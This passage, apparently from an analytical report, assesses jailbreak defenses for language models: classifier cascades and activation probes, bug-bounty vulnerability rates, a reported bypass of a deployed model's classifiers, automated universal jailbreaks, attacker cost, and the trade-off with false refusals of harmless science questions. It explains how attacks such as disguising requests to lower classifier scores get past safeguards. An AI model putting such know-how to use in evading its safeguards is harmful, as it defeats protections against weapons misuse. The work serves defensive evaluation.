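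The participants had help that a real attacker would lack. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep attacking the same system.

The demonstration shows that determined people could break a guarded system of this kind within a week, but it doesn't prove that the low-refusal system was weaker than the prototype. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the expected number in the prototype's 4,720 hours is about 1.3, with about a 28% chance of none. The two tests also used different rules and questions.

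### Cascades and probes

Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier first reads the prompt, then checks the reply in the context of that prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. But using a fairly large model to read every reply made the safeguards 50% more expensive.

The team built a cascade to reduce the compute needed. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because an exchange is blocked only if the larger one agrees. With other engineering improvements, the cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

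The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. The difficulty in training such a probe is that each label covers a whole exchange. If a conversation starts innocently and ends with a weapon recipe, training on every token equally would teach the probe to distrust the innocent opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give token *t* a weight of

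*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / sum over all tokens *j* of exp(*zⱼ*/*τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Tokens that look harmless then have little influence on the training loss. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm has a large influence, which suits a system where one false alarm can cut off the whole reply.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe and the larger classifier did better together than either did alone, and their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The production system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and then combines the scores:

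final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

### Whether the second-generation systems can be told apart

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack each design using eight CBRN questions, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. "Last generation" here means their own version of the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers.

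The 95% intervals below are exact Poisson intervals. Each gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, assuming vulnerabilities are found independently of each other and at a constant rate.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | 0.073% |
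| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 0.050% |

The production system's rate is 73% lower than the last generation's, but its estimate is based on a single vulnerability. Overlapping intervals don't show whether two rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. The production system received 22% of the 893,000 queries sent to the two systems. If both had the same true rate, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of being found in the production system. The chance of finding at most one there would be about 15%, so luck could explain the difference.

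The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier against the last generation and 11% for the cascade. The data also don't distinguish the three newer systems from one another. Combining them gives stronger evidence of improvement, because together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. A difference at least this favorable to the newer systems would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time.

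This suggests that reading the whole exchange helps, but the calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. One person may send thousands of queries while developing a single idea and then submit several versions of it, so queries are not independent trials and the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. The team also counted only queries from users who were refused more than 5% of the time. This excludes people who weren't red-teaming, but it could also exclude someone who had learned to avoid the classifiers.

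The contests changed too. From the cascade onward, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks while lowering them for narrower ones. The extra guidance probably made successful attacks easier to develop, and the lower rewards probably discouraged participants from submitting partial ones. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

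Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the production system had the longest minimum time to discovery, at 30 hours. But red-teamers found only one vulnerability in it, and a system with 13 will tend to have a shorter minimum even if every vulnerability is equally hard to find.

Universal jailbreaks were even rarer. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions with half the detail against the last generation, one did so against the exchange classifier, and none did so against the production system. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 1.1 such jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. For the cascade, the team reports only that no jailbreak in the bounty got answers to every question with detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is harder for an attacker to achieve than half the detail.

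Even so, red-teamers competing for substantial prizes found only one serious weakness in the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the system refused only one production query in 2,000. No other defense described so far has both figures at that level. The counts are too small to show that the system is more robust than its predecessors, but there is no sign that refusing a smaller share of queries than the last generation made it easier to break.

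### Two refusal rates for the old design

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% in the first paper. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the old design.

The 0.38% and 0.073% measure different things. Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without the chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations and found a difference of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. The 0.073% is the share of production queries refused in the first week after Cunningham and colleagues deployed their own CBRN version. Cunningham and colleagues also set stricter thresholds, aiming for 0.1% false positives on WildChat. Sharma and colleagues had allowed up to 5% on single-message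 WildChat prompts and up to 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench.

The refusal rate also depends on whether it is counted per query or per conversation. If a conversation contained five queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, about 0.25% of conversations would contain a refusal. The difference in units alone could account for much of the apparent drop from 0.38%.

The production figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic alongside the live system. It is the share of all traffic flagged, although Anthropic calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Since harmful CBRN requests are presumably rare, the false refusal rate on the same traffic can hardly be higher. The classifiers therefore add very few false refusals for an average customer.

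The production system's refusal rate is also higher than the cascade's 0.036%. Its clear advantage is that it needs about an eighth of the cascade's computation. Because the difference in vulnerabilities is so uncertain, the figures don't show that the production system balances robustness and refusals better.

### Refusals in chemistry and biology

Classifiers that flag 0.05% of all traffic could still flag a much higher share of traffic from chemists and biologists. In the first paper, the chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude refused 3.6% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On general traffic, the same classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

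Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on difficult questions mainly to the classifier's limited ability. When they compared classifiers of different sizes at the same detection rate, the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. This suggests that chemists could have fewer harmless questions flagged without attacks becoming easier, although the comparison used a low detection rate of 20%.

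For the newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues report only that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, without giving a rate. In the production system, the larger classifier can override some of these false alarms, but the probe contributes slightly more than half of the final score.

### Attacks from outside the bounty

The cascade did less well outside the bounty program. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers who weren't in the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The cascade's count of five vulnerabilities excludes these jailbreaks. Their conference abstract presents the cascade as the production-grade system and states that no attack drew answers comparable to an undefended model's on all eight questions. Because outside experts did find universal jailbreaks, that claim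 is best read as covering only the bounty program.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found a range of vulnerabilities in the classifiers, before and after deployment. The testers had access to several versions, including some for Opus 4 and 4.1.

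In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack using about 660,000 queries had produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. The announcement doesn't state which generation of the classifiers AISI attacked. It says human attackers had fully succeeded only once in over 3,700 hours. Those figures match the first-generation demonstration, but they may describe the defense's past record rather than the version AISI attacked.

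Zhu and colleagues provide clearer evidence about the newer design. They applied the UK institute's attack to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and scored the results with the latest deployed exchange classifier. The attack was their strongest jailbreak and evaded the classifier in 92% to 100% of tests, so the exchange classifier is also vulnerable to it. If their test left out the probe, the complete production system might still block some of these exchanges.

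The bounty on the production system couldn't have ruled out such an attack, because its participants sent 198,000 queries in total, less than a third of the number the UK institute's program used.

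## What happened when a deployed classifier was bypassed

A bug bounty measures how well a classifier resists attack, but not how the developer's later repairs affect ordinary customers. Claude Fable 5's history gives some evidence of those effects. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and by September 1 had changed its classifiers three times, first to stop a bypass and then twice to reduce false refusals.

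Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations because it is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 is open to the public, with classifiers that cover much more than the earlier ones did. At launch, Anthropic set them to flag a broad range of cybersecurity tasks and most requests about biology and chemistry. When they flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

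| Date (2026) | Change | Effect on harmless requests | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with very broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of all sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More flags on coding and debugging, no figure | Blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure |
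| September 1 | New cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session | No "critical severity" jailbreak found |

Every figure in the table comes from Anthropic. None of the announcements reports false refusals and attack success on the same test sets before and after a change.

### Harmless requests blocked at launch

The 5% launch figure is a share of sessions, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier production system refused. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The 5% also includes fallbacks on harmful requests, and it is an average that includes many customers who never ask about biology or security.

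For people who did ask about those subjects, fallbacks were common. On June 10 the question "What is protein?" triggered one, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though Fable soon answered it normally. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post, as Bai (2026) reported in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. On launch day Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might initially block some benign requests.

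Outside benchmarks give a better idea than complaints of how common a problem is, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects several. Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks in a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It refused about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, multi-step work. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

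Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA science test, give an estimate of how many of the test's questions Fable refused. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus therefore correctly answered about 38% of all questions after Fable refused them. Fable refused at least that share, and at most 44%, since it answered 56% correctly itself.

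Counting fallbacks also misses cases where a developer withholds help without notice. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, and users could not see this. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected 0.03% of traffic. It made the restriction visible after protests, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

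The launch evidence on robustness came from both static and adaptive tests. In a static test, one of Anthropic's outside partners combined harmful single-message requests with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and none worked. Bug bounty participants could adapt their attacks and still found no universal jailbreak. However, UK AISI had made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

### How the safety margin works

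As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why a margin also helps against jailbreaks.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10 by how dangerous they look. Plainly worded harmful requests score 7 or more, and disguising a request in a certain way lowers its score by 2. If the classifier blocks everything from 7 up, the disguise lets through harmful requests that would have scored between 7 and 9. If it blocks everything from 4 up, the disguise lets through only requests that would have scored between 4 and 6, so the classifier still stops every harmful one. However, the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 4 and 7, whether or not anyone attacks.

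An attacker can therefore bypass the classifier without getting anything dangerous, so an attack success rate that counted every such bypass would overstate the harm. But the margin protects only against disguises that lower a request's score by less than the margin. A universal jailbreak that lowered every score by 5 would also let through many harmful requests. This reasoning also assumes that the classifier's scores reflect real danger fairly well.

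### The bypass and its repair

Researchers at Amazon reported a method that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

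The severity of the bypass was disputed, and most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. The government's letter didn't explain its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its later account also mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else more determined attackers might have produced with the technique.

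Anthropic classes the bypass as minor, a category for attacks that reach into the safety margin or sometimes into ambiguous requests. It lists finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests, so by its own definitions this bypass seems to have gone beyond the margin. The case for low severity therefore depends more on the comparison with other models than on the margin. Anthropic's later decisions are consistent with a low severity rating, since the successor model, Fable 5.1, lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not develop exploits for them.

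Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the bypass, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack and doesn't show how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapted the technique to it. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but it gives no attack success rate from those tests.

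Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is probably because the attack resembles ordinary work. Anthropic described the technique as essentially a request to find and fix flaws in a program, and many programmers make the same request. Peng and colleagues had retrained a detector on known jailbreaks with hardly any rise in refusals, but their attacks included ciphers, which few harmless users send. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase in Fable's false refusals, so outsiders can't compare the two repairs directly.

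### The biology update of August 7

Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, made new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The company expected the largest benefit for everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, now to the newer Opus 5.

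Anthropic has described the 85% drop in fallbacks in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The classifier still blocks research topics, so a toxicologist gained little under either description. If all biology fallbacks fell by 85%, the requests that still fall back made up at most 15% of the original total. If the figure covers only elementary questions, the overall drop could be much smaller.

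Anthropic published no robustness figure with the update. It wrote only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research has both beneficial and dangerous applications). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has a section on robustness tests of the cybersecurity safeguards, but its table of contents lists no such section for biology.

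Such a test would be useful because the update could have helped attackers. When the classifier blocked nearly all biology requests, attackers had little reason to disguise a dangerous request as a health or homework question, because those questions also triggered fallbacks. Now they have a reason to try, and their success depends on how well the retrained classifier detects the disguise.

### Whether false refusals had to rise

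The June repair, made after an attack on a deployed system, led to more false refusals, but the increase may have been avoidable. Anthropic had less than three weeks between the export controls and the relaunch, and its most capable public model was offline the whole time, so it had a strong reason to accept a crude classifier that worked.

The August update suggests that the launch setting refused more harmless questions than its level of protection required. Blocking a question about what protein is can hardly have done much to prevent weapons development. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a very broad classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The launch setting may have been the best available in June, but retraining seems to have made a better one possible by August.

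The evidence for this is incomplete. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the blocking boundary moving closer to harmful requests, and Anthropic also says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Only the second change can reduce refusals without helping attackers. Attack success rates for the old and new classifiers would help show how much that change contributed.

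The changes in Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret for a different reason. Anthropic may have narrowed its definition of a false positive. According to the System Card, the new cybersecurity safeguards have a wider safety margin and yet cause fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The document defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Blocks inside the margin are intentional, so on a literal reading they don't count, although Anthropic had counted them in August. Under the narrower definition, a developer could widen the margin, refuse more harmless requests and still report fewer false positives.

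Anthropic attributes part of the 60% drop in interventions during coding sessions to its decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, which removes blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Two outside organizations tested the new safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan tested them with automated attacks. Anthropic reports no critical-severity jailbreak from its testing, which does not rule out less serious ones.

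### Lowering the cost of a false refusal

A developer can also reduce the harm from each false refusal with a fallback, which gives the user a weaker answer instead of none. In the Agents' Last Exam results collected in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much worse the fallback performs. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a plain refusal unless they turn the fallback on.

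Trusted access goes further by relaxing safeguards for people or institutions the developer has vetted. It helps even when a toxicologist and a poisoner send the same question, because vetting gives the developer evidence that isn't in the text.

Suppose answering a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. The developer should then block a request if the chance that it is harmful exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 members of the public who ask a certain toxicology question is malicious, the developer should refuse to answer the public. If vetting lowers that share to 1 in 100,000, the developer should answer vetted users. The same classifier score can therefore justify different decisions for different groups.

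Anthropic runs one verification program for the life sciences and another for cybersecurity. By September 1, Anthropic and the US government had enrolled the first life scientists, who received Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. A later model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available through both programs. The public version still sends many biology and cybersecurity requests to Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

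OpenAI's similar *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after reviewing their governance and their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. This supports the view that specialists bear much of the burden of false refusals at more than one company, but it doesn't provide a false refusal rate. Google reports rates for its Gemini probes, but they come from test prompts and don't show how a repair changed refusals for its customers.

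Trusted access doesn't help students, independent researchers and others who can't pass the vetting. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Vetting also gives attackers a new target, since a stolen account or a dishonest employee at an approved laboratory could get around the stricter safeguards without a jailbreak.

Moving some users to another model can also distort the measured false refusal rate. If biologists accounted for half of a classifier's false refusals but only a small share of its traffic, moving them would cut the rate nearly in half, even if the classifier didn't change.

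## Whether the worst case is the right standard

Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks when it relaunched Fable 5, and wrote in its relaunch post that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. It aimed instead to make jailbreaks difficult and to find the serious ones before criminals did. If a safeguard must stop every attacker to succeed, Fable 5's had already failed at relaunch, and its refusals of harmless requests achieved nothing. Those refusals may have been worthwhile if stopping enough attackers counts as success.

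### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues apply the same rule to jailbreak defenses and add that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. A developer can hardly keep a deployed safeguard secret, because anyone with an account can send it inputs and see which ones it blocks.

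Attackers can also share what they find. If an expert spends 100 hours developing a jailbreak and posts it online, and 1,000 people use it, that is six minutes of work per user. A defense that only experts can beat may therefore protect against amateurs only until an expert publishes. Good results against old attacks are also weak evidence that a defense will stop new ones. Most of the 12 defenses Nasr and colleagues tested were first reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but later attacks succeeded much more often.

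Nasr and colleagues make a fairly narrow claim about computing budgets. They write that if a cluster of graphics processors can beat a defense in 24 hours, the defense lacks the security of good cryptography, where an attack would take more computation than anyone can perform. That is surely right, but a defense can be much less secure than good cryptography and still stop most people who would misuse a chatbot. Nasr and colleagues asked whether each defense works, and they state that they did not set out to study how hard each one is to break.

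### The case against it as the only standard

One objection is that researchers can't measure progress against an attacker with no limits. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, compare jailbreaks with the older work on images. Image researchers had agreed on a limit to the pixel changes, so they could compare two defenses tested years apart. Jailbreakers have no such limit, and some studies also let them retrain the model. It also isn't clear what should count as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets a harmful output but learns nothing new.

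The lack of limits also makes the worst case hard to find. Programs reliably found the worst pixel changes, but people still find better jailbreaks than programs do. The measured "worst case" therefore depends on which people took part. Developers also patch commercial models without announcing it, so a later team may be testing a different system.

Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should state whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. To advance understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems, such as jailbreaks limited to adding a prefix of fixed length. Such a limit would make defenses comparable, but real attackers would ignore it. Image researchers faced the same difficulty. Rando and colleagues say that resisting small pixel changes was necessary but not sufficient for real security, citing the 2018 paper *Motivating the Rules of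 the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by Gilmer and colleagues.

None of this is a defense of static tests. Carlini and Tramèr helped write both the paper by Rando and colleagues and the one by Nasr and colleagues. Rando and colleagues also warn that newer models may be getting harder to break on average while the worst case has barely improved, and that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

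A different objection comes from developers, who mostly want to raise the attacker's costs. Let *S*(*c*) be the share of would-be attackers who are willing to spend at least *c* on a jailbreak. A defense that raises the price from *c*₀ to *c*₁ then stops

*S*(*c*₀) − *S*(*c*₁)

of them. Worst-case testing asks only whether anyone would still pay *c*₁. The developer also cares how many people give up below that price, though no study discussed so far has measured *S*. Publication of a working jailbreak brings the price close to zero for everyone until the developer repairs the defense.

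### Attacker cost in money and time

The price of finding a jailbreak varies enormously between models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, built a toolkit that recombines elements of known jailbreaks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker with this toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the price at more than $14,000, at least 240 times the price for Grok.

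The $14,000 comes from a search that found nothing, and it applies to an unskilled attacker using one toolkit. FAR.AI reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Some successful jailbreaks combined parts that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes. Still, the comparison shows that two deployed systems can differ greatly in a way that calling both "breakable" would hide. The announcement gives no false refusal rates, so it doesn't show whether the two stronger models refuse more harmless requests.

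Time is the other common measure of how hard a jailbreak is. In the bounty on Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours to develop, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants reported these hours themselves, and the average leaves out everyone who tried and failed. For the production system, the person who found the one serious vulnerability needed at least 30 hours, but all participants together spent about 1,736. Someone deciding whether to attempt a jailbreak should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours than 30, but a developer who faces hundreds of attackers should worry about the one who succeeds much sooner.

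Systems can also rank differently by the time it takes to find a vulnerability than by the number found per query. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in the cascade and the exchange classifier at almost the same rate per query, but they took less time to find those in the cascade, 33 hours on average. Hours of human work are also a poor measure when a program does the searching, as in the attack by the UK's AI Security Institute that used about 660,000 queries.

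The number of attempts matters as well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. In November 2026, the chance for help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed 51% of the time against Astra and 95% against Neon. One with 500 tries would almost certainly beat both, so Astra's fourfold advantage on a single attempt would matter little to someone that persistent. Real attempts aren't independent, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

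### How much ability a jailbreak costs

A successful jailbreak may produce poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond using two kinds of attack that had beaten the older classifiers. Both break a request into scattered pieces and disguise the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

The questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Measured from that baseline, the model kept

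(32.3 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 15%

of its advantage over guessing under the more damaging attack and 49% under the other. An attacker who had to use the more damaging one would get little from the model's expertise. A test that counts only whether the model answered would score the two attacks the same.

But a developer can't rely on this loss of ability. Cunningham and colleagues worried about how much it varied, because the variation suggests that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Later evidence supports this concern, since the strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tested on newer Claude models hardly reduced accuracy. The losses are a good reason to grade the quality of harmful answers when estimating present danger, but they don't protect against an attacker who keeps looking for a better method.

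### Account bans and monitoring

Most tests of jailbreak defenses examine only a prompt or a conversation, but a company can also watch an account over weeks and close it. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the accounts were used to write malware with Claude, and 6.5% to get help moving through a network the user had already broken into.

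Those figures show that monitoring catches some attackers, but not what share it catches, since people who escaped notice aren't in the sample. They also don't show how much a ban slows someone who can open another account.

Bans should matter most against attacks that need many queries. Suppose half of the UK institute's 660,000 queries had triggered a classifier, and the developer closed an account after 100 such flags. The attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. Both the share and the limit are invented. A test of the classifier alone does not measure how many accounts an attack would require.

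Monitoring also works better for some harms than for others. A break-in at a company may take days of requests, and the developer can cut it off partway. If a single answer is dangerous, closing the account afterward doesn't take it back. Monitoring also has false alarms. A security researcher who often sets off the classifiers might lose their account, which is worse than a refusal and wouldn't be counted in the false refusal rate.

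Rando and colleagues also see a problem with relying on many layers of defense and keeping them secret. This may well protect users, but it keeps outsiders from testing the system properly. Kerckhoffs's rule still applies to bans and monitoring, and a fair worst-case test would give the attacker several accounts and a description of what gets an account closed.

### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

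Developers and governments also need to decide how urgently to respond to a particular jailbreak. They had no common scale in June 2026, and two weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5, the severity of the bypass was still in dispute, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted. At the end of that month, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

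- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

In a fuller draft, Anthropic combined these into a scale for cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Raters add up the four scores and may then raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is zero, whatever the other scores are.

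The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The latest version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The four criteria, each rated from 0 to 3, are very similar to those in Anthropic's draft, and capability gain again has the most weight. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the framework was based on that draft. The Forum is taking comments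 until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

These scales rate one known jailbreak at a time, so they can't replace tests of a whole defense. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability in Anthropic's draft. That score fairly describes the danger today, but it could change as soon as someone else finds or publishes the technique. People who find jailbreaks are more likely to keep them confidential if they have somewhere to report them. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, but most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

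The moving baseline could also reward weak safeguards. If Grok 4.5 will give a certain kind of help for $58, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 adds almost nothing, and its rating falls. The lower rating correctly reflects what the attacker gains, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' failures as a reason not to fix its own.

The same baseline has an advantage for harmless users. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that no other widely available model can find. It would rather allow searches for flaws that other models can find too, although its safety margin still blocks many of these searches. As other models improve, more requests should be allowed, and a refusal that was justified in June may be unnecessary a year later.

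### How the standard changes the verdict on over-refusal

A defense can be worth its false refusals because it stops one group of attackers, even if it does nothing against another. Suppose a filter adds 20,000 false refusals a month. Each month 1,000 casual attackers try to misuse the model, and each success does as much harm as 100 false refusals. Five experts also try, and all of them get past the filter. The filter is still worth using if it prevents more than 200 successful casual attacks a month.

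| (invented numbers) | Attackers stopped | Harm prevented, in false refusals | Cost in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attackers, no public jailbreak | 900 of 1,000 | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Casual attackers, after an expert publishes one | 100 of 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Experts | 0 of 5 | 0 | 20,000 |

The filter is clearly worth having in the first row. It must stop 200 casual attackers a month to break even, so after publication it does more harm than good unless the developer repairs it quickly. If only the experts can do serious damage, the filter never helps, and a stricter one would help only if it stopped some of them.

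Circuit Breakers on Llama 3 show a milder version of this. Their extra refusals of harmless requests might be acceptable if the likely attackers use standard automated attacks, which rarely succeeded, but seem much harder to justify if those attackers resemble the human red-teamers, who succeeded on about half of the requests.

A strict pass-or-fail standard can also undervalue a useful filter. Suppose one success by an expert would do as much harm as a billion false refusals. A filter that lowered the chance of such a success from 1% to 0.9% would justify a million false refusals, even if a determined red team could beat it. For the gravest harms, evaluators should therefore test against the strongest attacker, but they should report how often the attacker succeeds and how much effort it takes, not just whether it happens.

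### Matching the standard to the harm

Worst-case testing is appropriate for weapons that could kill many people, because even a few successful attacks would be too many and the attackers may be patient and well funded. Developers should test against skilled attackers who know the defense's design, and look above all for universal jailbreaks that give detailed answers. They should also assume that a jailbreak will spread. However dangerous the weapon is, this standard justifies a wide safety margin only if the margin makes those attackers' work harder, rather than mainly blocking students who ask about proteins.

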